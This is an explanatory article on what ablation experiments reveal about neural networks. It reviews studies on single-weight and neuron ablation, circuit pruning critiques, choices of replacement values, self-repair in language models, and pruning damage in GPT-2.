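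Ablating single weights can still reveal something that a neuron's activation doesn't show. Neuron 2461 in Drori's sparse model is strongly positive on words such as "said" and "whispered" and strongly negative on "is" and "are", so it looks like a detector of speech verbs. It has 86 nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effect on any single prediction. Six positive weights matter on speech verbs, three negative ones matter on words such as "thought" and "believed", and seven matter around commas and full stops. Some inputs therefore push the neuron down on verbs similar to the ones it responds to, which can't be seen from the activation alone.

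But this picture of the neuron is incomplete. The other 66 weights had effects below the noise floor when removed one at a time, but they could still have a large joint effect because of the cross terms. Some of the 20 weights also fail the test. For example, the rule for a weight that seems to respond to "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27.

A weight can also fail because the rules are too limited. One weight stops the OpenAI model from closing a string too early. The best rule for it scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The best score rose to 0.83 once rules could refer to tokens up to eight positions back. Most of the rules in the study check the current token against a short list, and none could express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim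 therefore regard their rates as a lower bound.

The test also seems biased towards weights with immediate effects. The language model is given the tokens where predictions changed, and the test restores the weight at the tokens its rule picks out. In the string circuit, the quote-type neuron acts on the opening quote, but the prediction changes at the end of the string. Restoring one of the neuron's weights only at the end would recover nothing, even if the rule described the affected predictions perfectly.

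### Drori's objection to the small circuits

Zeroing one weight leaves the rest of the model running almost as before. The circuit search removes nearly all of the model, and Drori argues that what remains can solve the task in a way that the original model doesn't. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of the three tasks, and two of them did on the remaining task.

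Drori then used the same search to look for a circuit that completes sentences absurdly. In the normal task, "when mia was at the park," should continue with "she", and a sentence about Leo with "he". In the absurd version, the right answer is "when" after a female name and "is" after a male name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got over 95% of these right, while the normal task took about 10 nodes for similar performance. There was no reason for the model to learn the absurd task, so finding a small, accurate circuit is weak evidence that the model uses that circuit.

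The circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. The original model chose the pronoun using an attention head that attended to the name, but in the pruned circuit the same head attended equally to every token. One node that was positive on male names in the original model was negative on female names after pruning. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model.

The circuits could also give different answers from the model on slightly different prompts. Drori pruned a model on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him" and the two names always have opposite genders. A circuit can choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Of 100 searches with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those found only the second method. That method fails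 when both names have the same gender, yet the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those prompts.

One commenter on Drori's post, who had seen similar results in other work, suggested that this happens because each removal has side effects, and with enough nodes to choose from, a search can find a set whose side effects cancel to produce almost any answer. Drori found another possible cause in the final rescaling of the residual stream. Pruning shrinks the stream and the rescaling magnifies what is left, so a few nodes can have an effect that originally took many. Holding the rescaling at its original values led to much larger circuits. These circuits generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so the rescaling can't be the whole explanation.

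Drori also zeroed nodes one at a time in the full model and ranked them by how much the task loss rose. The circuits contained few of the top 20, and many of the missing nodes were active on nearly all text. Drori suspects that these nodes act like a constant that keeps later activations in their normal range, much as massive activations seem to do in large models. If so, a large effect from removing such a node doesn't show that it takes part in the task or that the search should have included it.

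The replies mostly concerned how to remove nodes. Drori set them to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. With averages, a circuit would have needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. Drori accepts in hindsight that averages might have been more faithful. One commenter reported the opposite, that averages generally gave smaller circuits. The commenter who had described cancelling side effects proposed letting an adversary choose which unwanted nodes to remove and which to leave in. A circuit would then have to work under the worst choice, so the search couldn't rely on one convenient combination.

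Another commenter compared the result to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that large untrained networks contain small subnetworks that can learn a task well. If a search always finds something useful, finding it is little evidence against the circuits. Drori replied that lottery tickets still need training, whereas earlier studies had achieved good performance on image tasks by only masking parts of a random network. The commenter conceded the point.

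Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely harms the task. This doesn't answer Drori, because removing a node can do harm whatever its role. Their test of a circuit that counts nested brackets is stronger evidence. According to their analysis, the circuit averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full, unpruned model made this mistake. This is good evidence for that circuit, but they examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, while the 16-fold figure is an average over 20 tasks.

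Drori objects to the pruning method, not to sparse training itself, and would like to see the comparison of circuit sizes repeated with a more faithful method. The objection applies much less to the single-weight results, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't search through combinations of removals. They do search through 100 rules for each weight, but they test on new text to guard against choosing a rule that fits only by chance.

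### From sparse models to dense ones

Some findings from sparse models do apply to dense ones. In the bracket task, dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, so both kinds may count brackets in a similar way. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. In a sparse model, they changed one channel that distinguishes double from single quotes. When they translated the change and applied it to the dense model, the probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary.

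Neither experiment shows that individual dense weights have functions. A bridge can map one channel of the sparse model to a combination of many coordinates in the dense one, and thousands of weights may read from or write to that combination. The two models could use the same algorithm even if no weight in the dense model corresponds to a weight in the sparse one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim accept that their method doesn't work well on the stored weights of dense models, and hope to apply it to learned components instead.

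The closest comparison is between Drori's two models, which had the same training text and basic design. However, they may differ in more than sparsity. Drori's only listed dense model has a residual stream 128 coordinates wide, while the sparse ones have at least 1,024, and extra width gives a network more room to represent concepts separately. Comparing models of equal width, from fully dense to 99% zeros, would show how the share of interpretable weights changes with sparsity alone, and whether that share is close to zero when, say, half of the weights are nonzero.

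## What does removing a whole neuron or channel show?

In an ordinary dense network, one weight's effect is usually too small to interpret, so researchers more often remove a whole neuron or channel. They have done this in image classifiers for years, and a 2018 disagreement shows how much the conclusion depends on what they measure.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked whether the units that respond mainly to one class of image are the ones a classifier needs most. They tested a small fully connected network on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network on small photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They set the activation of one neuron or channel to zero at a time and measured the change in loss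 on test images. For each unit they also calculated

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class with the highest average, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 on one class and 1 on the rest scores 0.8. A score of 1 means that the unit is active on only one class.

Selectivity was a poor predictor of importance. In the MNIST network, its rank correlation with the damage from ablation was 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had almost no effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of that correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying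 highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

The index ignores the size of a unit's activations, how often it is active, and its outgoing weights, all of which affect its importance. Because the index is a ratio, a unit that averages 0.009 on one class and 0.001 on the rest scores 0.8, the same as a unit that averages 9 and 1, although with the same outgoing weights it contributes a thousandth as much. A unit that is active on only one image gets the maximum score. Morcos and colleagues found much the same pattern with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class, but that measure also ignores the outgoing weights.

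### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by measuring accuracy on each class as well as overall. They removed channels one at a time from two classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18. They trained both networks on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One channel in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. The test set has 200 images per class, so the network lost about 150 correct answers out of 73,000 images, and these two classes account for 76 of them. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, which by itself reduces overall accuracy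 by only 0.14 points. For more than half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. In the three layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, removing a single channel never changed overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will always do badly by chance. Suppose an ablation changes whether the answer is right on 5% of images, equally often in each direction. With 200 images per class, the worst class would still lose about 5 points. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50 images in each, it would lose about 10. Zhou and colleagues ran a control that deals with most of this problem. They applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotated back. Removing these random directions hurt the worst-affected class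 less than removing real channels did.

The class-level damage was also partly predictable. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different starting points. They used three of them to fit a simple classifier that predicts which class will be damaged most by removing a channel, based on the channel's response to each class. On the other two copies, the predictions were correct about 38% of the time.

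The two sets of results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective channels reduced overall accuracy slightly less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but reduced accuracy more on the class each channel affected most. Overall accuracy is an average over all 365 scene classes, so removing a channel that matters for only one class hardly changes it. Removing a channel that plays a small role in many classes can change it more.

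Averaging can't explain everything, though. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only 10 classes, so removing a unit that a whole class depended on would lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, which would be hard to miss. Yet removing many of the selective neurons in the MNIST network had almost no effect. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), which shares two authors with the original study, reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between a unit's selectivity and the damage to the worst-affected class. Some selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant, perhaps because other units carry the same information. A unit's selectivity therefore suggests which class to test, but it takes ablation to show whether the network depends on the unit for that class.

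### Twenty neurons and ten digits

Single neurons matter much more in a very small network. Meyes and colleagues removed neurons from a digit classifier with 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. The intact network classified 94.6% of test images correctly.

| Neuron removed (first layer) | Overall accuracy lost (percentage points) | Main effect on individual digits |
|---|---|---|
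| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 | Accuracy on 5 rises by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | Parts of 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mostly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little change |

Neuron 19 is the easiest to describe because removing it mainly affects the digit 1, but it is far from the most important. Removing neuron 12 does about four times as much damage, spread over several digits that don't form an obvious category. Meyes and colleagues suggest that neuron 12 represents features these digits share.

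Neuron 20 seems to matter for certain ways of writing a 1, 6 or 9, rather than for whole digit classes. When Meyes and colleagues arranged the test images on a map by similarity, most of the new errors from removing it were close together within each digit. This pattern wouldn't show up in accuracy per digit, just as the bed channel's effect wouldn't show up in overall accuracy.

The gain on the digit 5 after removing neuron 3 is harder to interpret. Meyes and colleagues think training may have traded a few correct 5s for more correct answers on other digits. But the damaged network may simply classify more images as 5s. A network that classified every image as a 5 would get every 5 right, so class accuracy needs to be read together with the number of other digits misclassified as 5s.

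### One neuron for each Sudoku cell

A Sudoku puzzle is a 9 × 9 grid in which every row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on records of a program solving 2.7 million puzzles. Each move is one token that gives a cell and a digit, so there are 729 possible moves. The trained model solves 97.5% of new puzzles.

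They looked for neurons that respond to forced cells, which are empty cells where the rules leave only one possible digit. For each cell and each neuron in the last layer, they compared the neuron's average activation when the cell was forced with its highest average when the cell had any other number of possible digits. Most pairs showed almost no difference, but 91 of the layer's 3,456 neurons stood out. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and 10 have two.

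Kniazev and Fijalkow then collected 1,000 new boards with two forced cells each. They found which of the two cells the model was about to fill and replaced the activation of that cell's neuron, or both neurons if it had two, with the average value. The logit of the correct digit in that cell fell by 11.4, and its probability fell by 0.59. The logit of the correct move in the other forced cell rose by 0.66.

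The average loss on these boards would also have risen a lot, by roughly 5 nats given the logit changes above. The solving program fills forced cells in random order, so each of the two moves is the recorded next move about half the time. But an ablation that damaged the whole model, as removing Llama-7B's super weight does, could cause the same increase, so the average loss alone wouldn't show which had happened.

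The second forced cell distinguishes between these explanations because it is on the same board, in the same run of the model, and requires the same kind of move. If the ablation had disrupted the final rescaling of the residual stream or a general ability to play Sudoku, the logit for the second cell's correct move should have fallen too. It rose slightly instead, so the neuron's effect is specific to its own cell. The comparison covers only forced cells, so it doesn't show how the ablation affects moves in cells that are still open.

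### Neurons in language models

Ordinary text rarely provides such a well-matched comparison. Language models also have far more neurons, so most recent experiments remove them in sets and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

Comparing against random units can change the conclusion considerably. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used 500 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each grammatical rule to find the 1% of a model's units most involved in that rule. Replacing their activations with a mean lowered accuracy on another 500 pairs by 7.88% on average across rules and models. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%. Only about a quarter of the first drop was therefore specific to the chosen units, though without the random comparison all of it could easily have been attributed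 to grammar.

A similar test gave a clearer result for the neurons that Liu and colleagues associated with stories. When these neurons were ablated in GPT-2-Small, the increase in loss had a correlation of 0.84 with story-likeness, compared with an average of −0.04 for 10 random sets of the same size. The correlations were 0.65 and 0.02 in Gemma-2-2B, and 0.65 and 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B. After the ablation, stories written by the Gemma and Llama models also scored about 0.75 points lower for the ordering of events on a five-point scale, compared with 0.09 for random sets. The effects on a multiple-choice test of story endings in English were much smaller. Accuracy was 1.3 points lower than with random ablation in Gemma and 0.3 points higher in Llama.

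Random neurons may still be too weak a control. Liu and colleagues chose their neurons because the activations rise as texts become more like stories. Setting a neuron to zero changes the model more when the neuron's activation is far from zero, so some extra damage on stories is likely whatever the chosen neurons do. A stricter control would use neurons that are equally active on stories but that other evidence suggests do something else.

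*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the Sudoku design. For each of several domains, the study selected the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the largest estimated contribution to correct answers. Removing the language neurons lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points on language tasks and by 0.4 points in the other domains. Removing the other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by 0.4 points. This is a harder test than a comparison with random neurons, because the other domains' neurons also had large estimated contributions. In the main analysis, removing a neuron meant replacing its activation with its value on a matched alternative input. Zero and mean ablation gave the same pattern. Like the story results, these results come from removing whole sets of neurons together.

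### How much the replacement value matters

Li and Janson measured how much of an ablation's damage is spoofing, meaning damage caused by the replacement value rather than by the loss of information. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a part's value with the constant that least damages the model's predictions. Zero, mean and resample ablation remove the same information as optimal ablation, so any extra damage they do must be spoofing.

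Li and Janson tested GPT-2-Small on prompts where the model has to supply one of two names. For the median part, the loss increase under optimal ablation was 11% of the increase under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation and 33% of that under mean ablation. So spoofing accounted for 89% of the damage from zero ablation and two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation. They also ranked the parts by importance and compared each ranking with one from matched prompts in which only the names differed. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. The parts were attention heads and whole neuron layers, so the percentages may be different for single neurons.

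Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation. Morcos and colleagues found that it did significantly more in their CIFAR-10 network. The ReLU is a likely reason, because it sets many activations to exactly zero. Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 on 5% of images and zero on the rest. Setting it to zero changes nothing on 95% of images, while setting it to its mean of 0.5 gives every image a value that the channel never normally takes. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which studies models that score other models' answers, uses zero ablation because mean ablation gave more variable results, though stable results may still be affected by spoofing.

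Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared more replacement values by ablating large random shares of what attention heads compute before their output matrix. Besides zero and the mean, they tried each unit's most common value (its "peak") and values from runs on random tokens or generated text. The table gives next-word accuracy for Mistral-7B and the loss for RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words.

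| Replacement value | Mistral-7B accuracy, 50% removed | RoBERTa loss, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 60.1% | 3.75 |
| Peak | 51.3% | 13.53 |
| Mean | 49.7% | 13.31 |
| Zero | 48.0% | 12.99 |
| From random tokens | 26.1% | 11.32 |
| From generated text | 17.9% | 20.85 |

The three constants gave similar results, and Pochinkov and colleagues point out that most of these units have activations centred on zero. Substituting values from other inputs usually did much more damage, but in RoBERTa, with 90% of the units removed, values from random tokens did the least damage.

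The distribution of activations seems to explain much of the disagreement between studies. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, the damage from zero ablation and from mean ablation correlated at 0.988 or more in five families of models whose mean activations are close to zero. In GPT-2, where mean activations are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Checking a neuron's average and typical range before ablating it gives a good idea of whether the choice between zero and mean ablation will matter.

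The choice of which parts to remove can matter far more than the choice between zero and mean ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B that it had identified as important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with about 6% for five random heads.

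Tests of sufficiency are more sensitive to the choice of replacement value because they replace almost the whole model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the three usual values gave results within seven percentage points of each other when the researchers removed parts from an otherwise intact model. When they kept only a circuit and replaced everything else, 33% of predictions survived with zeros and 3% with values from other inputs. The higher figure is misleading because zeroing the rest of the model also removes the parts that lower the predicted token's logit, so that logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

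Setting stored weights to zero has nearly the same effect as setting them to the average weight in the matrix, which is tiny compared with the weights it replaces. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods by damaging 75% or 100% of the weights in parts of Gemma-3-1B, and the typical difference in KL divergence was about 2%. Replacing a weight's contribution with its mean is a different operation, and its results can differ a lot from those of zero ablation.

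### What the neuron represents

Even with a better replacement value, a researcher can miss some of a neuron's functions. Suppose a neuron is active on French text and on legal documents, and removing it raises the loss on both. A researcher who compares French with everyday English will find a clear effect and may call it a French neuron. The comparison is sound, but it doesn't include legal documents. Measuring KL divergence over a broad sample of text first would show where else the neuron matters.

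A neuron with a single function can also be easy to mislabel. The Sudoku ablation measured the logit of the correct digit, which fell by 11.4, so it would be natural to conclude that the neuron works out which digit belongs in the cell. Its outgoing weights rule this out. Kniazev and Fijalkow multiplied them by the final matrix and found that the neuron raises all nine digits for its cell by almost the same amount, about 3.00 logits with a standard deviation of 0.10. Its average effect on other empty cells is −0.02. (The ablation effect is probably larger than 3.00 because that figure is per unit of activation.)

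The model chooses the digit earlier. Just before the last neuron layer, the correct digit already ranks first among the nine in 98.77% of forced cells. The neuron then makes the model fill that cell, and the model picks the correct digit because it already ranked first. The model needs the neuron to make the move, but the neuron doesn't represent the digit. Measuring the logits of the eight wrong digits in the same cell during the ablation would also show this, since they should fall by about as much as the correct digit's logit.

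The story experiments have a similar problem, but the answer is less clear. Besides neurons, Liu and colleagues selected features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a larger set of units meant to be easier to interpret. Some of the features most strongly correlated with story-likeness have automatically generated descriptions such as "punctuation and sentence endings". Stories may have more sentence breaks than the other texts. If so, a unit that tracks full stops would pass the same selection test, and removing it could harm predictions on stories more than on other texts. Testing this would require stories with few sentence breaks and non-narrative texts with many.

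## If no single removal matters, are the parts unimportant?

Ablating one part tests whether the network can work without it while everything else stays in place. It doesn't show what happens when other parts are missing too, as two small examples illustrate.

In the first example, a unit turns on when its total is above zero. Two duplicate connections each contribute +5, and everything else contributes −3. In the second example, the total is one answer's logit minus the only other answer's logit. Two opposing connections contribute +5 and −5 on the same inputs, and everything else contributes +2.

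| Connections removed | Total with duplicates | Total with opposites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 (on) | 2 |
| The first | 2 (on) | −3 |
| The second | 2 (on) | 7 |
| Both | −3 (off) | 2 |

Removing either duplicate alone doesn't change the unit's output, but removing both turns the unit off. With the opposites, if the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of the two answers, removing the first connection raises the average loss by 2.33 nats and removing the second raises it by 0.47, but removing both changes nothing.

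The two connections could be weights in the same neuron. A neuron can therefore matter even if none of its weights matters by itself, and it can be useless even if removing any one of its weights does harm. These are extreme cases of the cross terms in the loss expansion. Keeping the signs of the effects helps with the opposites, because −5 and +5 add up to zero, which is their joint effect on the total. It doesn't help with the duplicates, because both single effects are zero.

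Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, describe another pattern, in which two neurons are each either on or off and the right class depends on whether exactly one of them is on. Neither activation carries any information about the class by itself, but together they determine it. If all four combinations are equally common, removing either neuron cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%, and removing the other as well doesn't lower it further. The separate losses add up to 100 percentage points, twice the loss from removing both neurons.

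### Pairs and larger groups of neurons

Trained networks show similar interactions. Amjad and colleagues credit Meyes and colleagues with finding that removing two neurons together often does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. The original experiment used the small digit classifier whose first layer has 20 neurons, giving 190 possible pairs. The excess damage was greatest for neurons 4 and 16. For one pair, the network classified more than half of the 6s correctly with either neuron removed alone, but misclassified those same 6s with both removed.

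Meyes and colleagues take this as evidence of redundancy, meaning that the two neurons represent some of the same features. But the same pattern can appear in accuracy without any redundancy. Suppose the right digit leads by 3 logits and each neuron adds 2 to that lead. Removing one neuron leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays right, while removing both makes it wrong. The effects on the lead add up exactly, and neither neuron is a backup for the other. Measuring the logits would distinguish the two explanations.

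Removing two neurons together can also improve accuracy by more than the sum of their separate improvements. Removing neuron 5 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 percentage points and removing neuron 10 raised it by 0.45, but removing both raised it by 5.16. As with the single removals, the damaged network may just be classifying more images as 5s.

Amjad and colleagues removed larger groups of neurons from classifiers trained on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. They ranked the neurons in each layer by how much their activity reveals about the class, then removed more and more of them. In the fourth hidden layer, which has 500 neurons, they had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons before the network could no longer classify images. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance. In the third layer, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 disabled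 the network, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. Removing one neuron at a time could show small effects in both layers without revealing this difference.

### Self-repair in language models

Some backups do little until another part fails. Researchers call it self-repair when later parts of the network make up for an ablated part within the same run, without any change to the weights. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues described it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model and prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played.

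They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with the final rescaling held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes under resample ablation. They repeated the ablation with 15 alternative prompts because the results varied a lot. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and also disturbs later layers that use its output.

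To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer and measured the direct effects of the later layers again. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed much more after they ablated an earlier attention layer, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. On average, this compensation was only partial. The result was surprising because the model had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and so makes backups useful.

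Later neuron layers also reduced the damage, but they did so by subtracting less. In the intact model, they lower the logit that the attention layers raise, and this lowering shrank after the ablation. Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to a logit and a later neuron layer responds by subtracting 2. Removing the attention layer's contribution also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 4. The total effect is half the direct effect, even though the model contains no backup.

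Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured self-repair in GPT-2-Small on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Earlier work had identified three "name mover" attention heads, which help copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads. Removing the three name movers lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

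An increase in the backups' contribution doesn't prove that they prevented the damage. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again, this time holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The right answer's lead fell by a further 0.57 logits, so the backups' response had been supporting it.

Backups make importance scores from the intact model misleading. Gong and colleagues tested how well several scores could pick out the eight backups among the 141 heads that aren't name movers. They report the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.60, and the best estimate from the intact model scored 0.67. More data can't help identify a backup that is completely inactive until another head fails, because it can look identical to a head that never does anything.

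Their own method ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set S, which here is the three name movers. The score for head u is

score(u) = effect of removing u with S missing − effect of removing u with S present

This scored 0.94. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the score to about 0.40, so the score depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged. The evidence from other sets of heads is weaker. The score was positively correlated with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires a researcher to choose S in advance.

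### Replacing a value or deleting it

Two experiments can give different results about a part's importance even without self-repair. In a single-author preprint, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) explains why with a simple model in which several parts add to a score whose sign determines the answer.

Suppose three parts each contribute 1 to the score on input A and −0.5 on input B, and the rest of the network contributes 0.5 on both. The total score is 3.5 on A and −1 on B.

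| Change made on input B | Score | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | – |
| Give one part its value from A | 0.5 | Yes |
| Set one part to zero | −0.5 | No |
| Set all three parts to zero | 0.5 | Yes |

Patching any one part changes the answer, so each looks decisive, while deleting any one part leaves the answer unchanged, so each looks dispensable. No part changes its behaviour to compensate for another. If α(x) is a part's activity on input x and β is its effect on the score per unit of activity, the changes on input B are

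patching: β(α(A) − α(B))

deleting: −β α(B)

Patching measures the difference between the part's values on the two inputs, and deleting measures its value on one of them, so a small effect from one doesn't rule out a large effect from the other. If a part contributes 10 on both inputs, patching it has no effect, but deleting it lowers the score by 10. Llama-2's massive activations, which act as constants, behave much like this.

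Mean ablation is closer to patching in this example. A part's average over A and B is 0.25, so replacing −0.5 with the average raises the score by 0.75, half as much as patching does. The disagreement therefore depends on the replacement value.

The disagreement depends on whether the experiment replaces a component of a part's output or deletes it. Khemais presents it as a difference between editing activations and editing weights, but the same paper proves that deleting the same component has the same effect whether the researcher edits the activation or the weights that carry it forward. In five small transformers, the two methods differed by less than 0.00001 logits, which is rounding error.

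Khemais tested the theory on small transformers that look up a value in a list of three key-value pairs. In the plain format, the prompt contains the key itself. In the scrambled format, it contains a different token, which the network has to map to the key. In one network, patching the output of the first neuron layer from one format to the other changed 85% of the answers. Deleting the directions in which that output differed between formats left 57% of the answers correct. The two experiments disagree, but the part isn't dispensable. Khemais studied only networks that were at least 95% accurate when intact, so the deletion lowered accuracy by roughly 40 points.

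In another of these networks, a second deletion reversed the effect of the first. Deleting one direction from an attention head made the network treat plain keys as scrambled ones on 93% of the plain test inputs, while it still answered 96% of the scrambled inputs correctly. When Khemais also deleted part of the same layer's neuron output, the network answered 99.7% of the plain inputs correctly and treated scrambled tokens as plain keys on 97.7% of the scrambled inputs. A researcher who made only the joint deletion might conclude that the attention head has nothing to do with the plain format.

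### What pruning shows

Pruning tests many small removals together. Magnitude pruning removes the parts with the smallest weights. Activation-aware methods also account for how active or informative a part is on real data, so they may keep a small weight if its input is large. Amjad and colleagues use activity in this way to rank neurons. In their clothing-image classifier, removing the 50 lowest-ranked of the 100 neurons in the second layer had a negligible effect.

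GPT-2 is much less tolerant. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed whole attention heads or neurons from GPT-2 small without retraining it. They measured perplexity on simple stories and accuracy on 300 sentences where the model must choose between two names.

| Removed from GPT-2 | Perplexity | Accuracy on names | Right name's lead (logits) |
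|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.54 | 94.8% | 2.94 |
| 30% of heads, smallest weights first | 23.37 | 51.4% | 0.20 |
| 30% of heads, at random | 140.10 | 36.4% | −0.71 |
| 30% of neurons, smallest weights first | 74.61 | 17.7% | −2.48 |
| 30% of neurons, at random | 102.09 | 35.6% | −0.90 |
| 70% of neurons, smallest weights first | 18,934 | 42.2% | −0.69 |

Even the mildest of these removals doubles the perplexity, raising the loss by about 0.7 nats. Removing 30% of the neurons by size raises the loss by about 1.9 nats. Removing single weights throughout the network is finer and may do less harm for the same share of parameters.

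When pruning does little damage, the network can do without the whole removed set, given what remains, but this doesn't show that each removed weight was idle. In the duplicates example, a pruning method could remove either connection without damage, so two researchers could remove different connections and each report that theirs was unnecessary. The network would fail if both were removed. In the opposites example, a method could remove both connections without damage, even though each had a large effect while the other was present. Many removed weights may also make small contributions that only a joint test can detect, as the pruning of virtual weights showed.

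Recovery after retraining is even weaker evidence that the removed parts were unimportant. Meyes and colleagues removed 25% of the channels from one of two important layers of the image classifier VGG-19, then retrained the network. After one pass through the training images, its accuracy (how often the right class was among its top five answers) was within about 1 percentage point of the original. They repeated the cycle until only about 20% of the layer's channels were left, and accuracy still recovered to within 4 points. Before retraining, the removals had lowered accuracy by up to 30 points in some cases, so the removed channels had been useful, and the remaining weights learned to make up for their loss.

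### A circuit that points to the wrong name

The most surprising result in the GPT-2 table comes from removing 30% of the neurons, chosen by size. Accuracy falls to 17.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model usually picks the wrong name. Yet Faumi and Sumanathilaka left every attention head unchanged, including all 26 in the known circuit for this task.

The heads' contributions changed because their inputs had changed. In the intact model, the name movers together added 3.576 to the right name's lead. After the pruning, they subtracted 1.102. The backups went from adding 0.427 to subtracting 0.511. Two of the main name movers still copied a name to the output, but it was usually the wrong one, because they now gave it 60% and 65% of their attention, compared with 12% and 5% for the right name.

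Removing more neurons weakened the reversal. With 70% of them gone, the name movers subtracted only about 0.16 and accuracy rose to 42.2%, although the model's general ability had collapsed. Accuracy closer to 50% here means the model has almost no preference left, so the increase is not a recovery.

The explanation for the reversal is uncertain. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the pruning removed the largest neurons, which carried the information about names and positions that the heads need. But they describe removing the neurons with the smallest incoming weights. If that description is right, neurons ranked as unimportant by size were jointly essential for this task.

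They argue that standard tests can miss this kind of damage. Perplexity does rank this model above the one with 30% of its heads removed at random, although the second model is better on names. But perplexity had risen more than sixfold, and an accuracy of 17.7% is hard to overlook, so anyone who ran these tests would know that something was badly wrong, though not that the circuit had reversed. The study also covers only one small model with one random seed.

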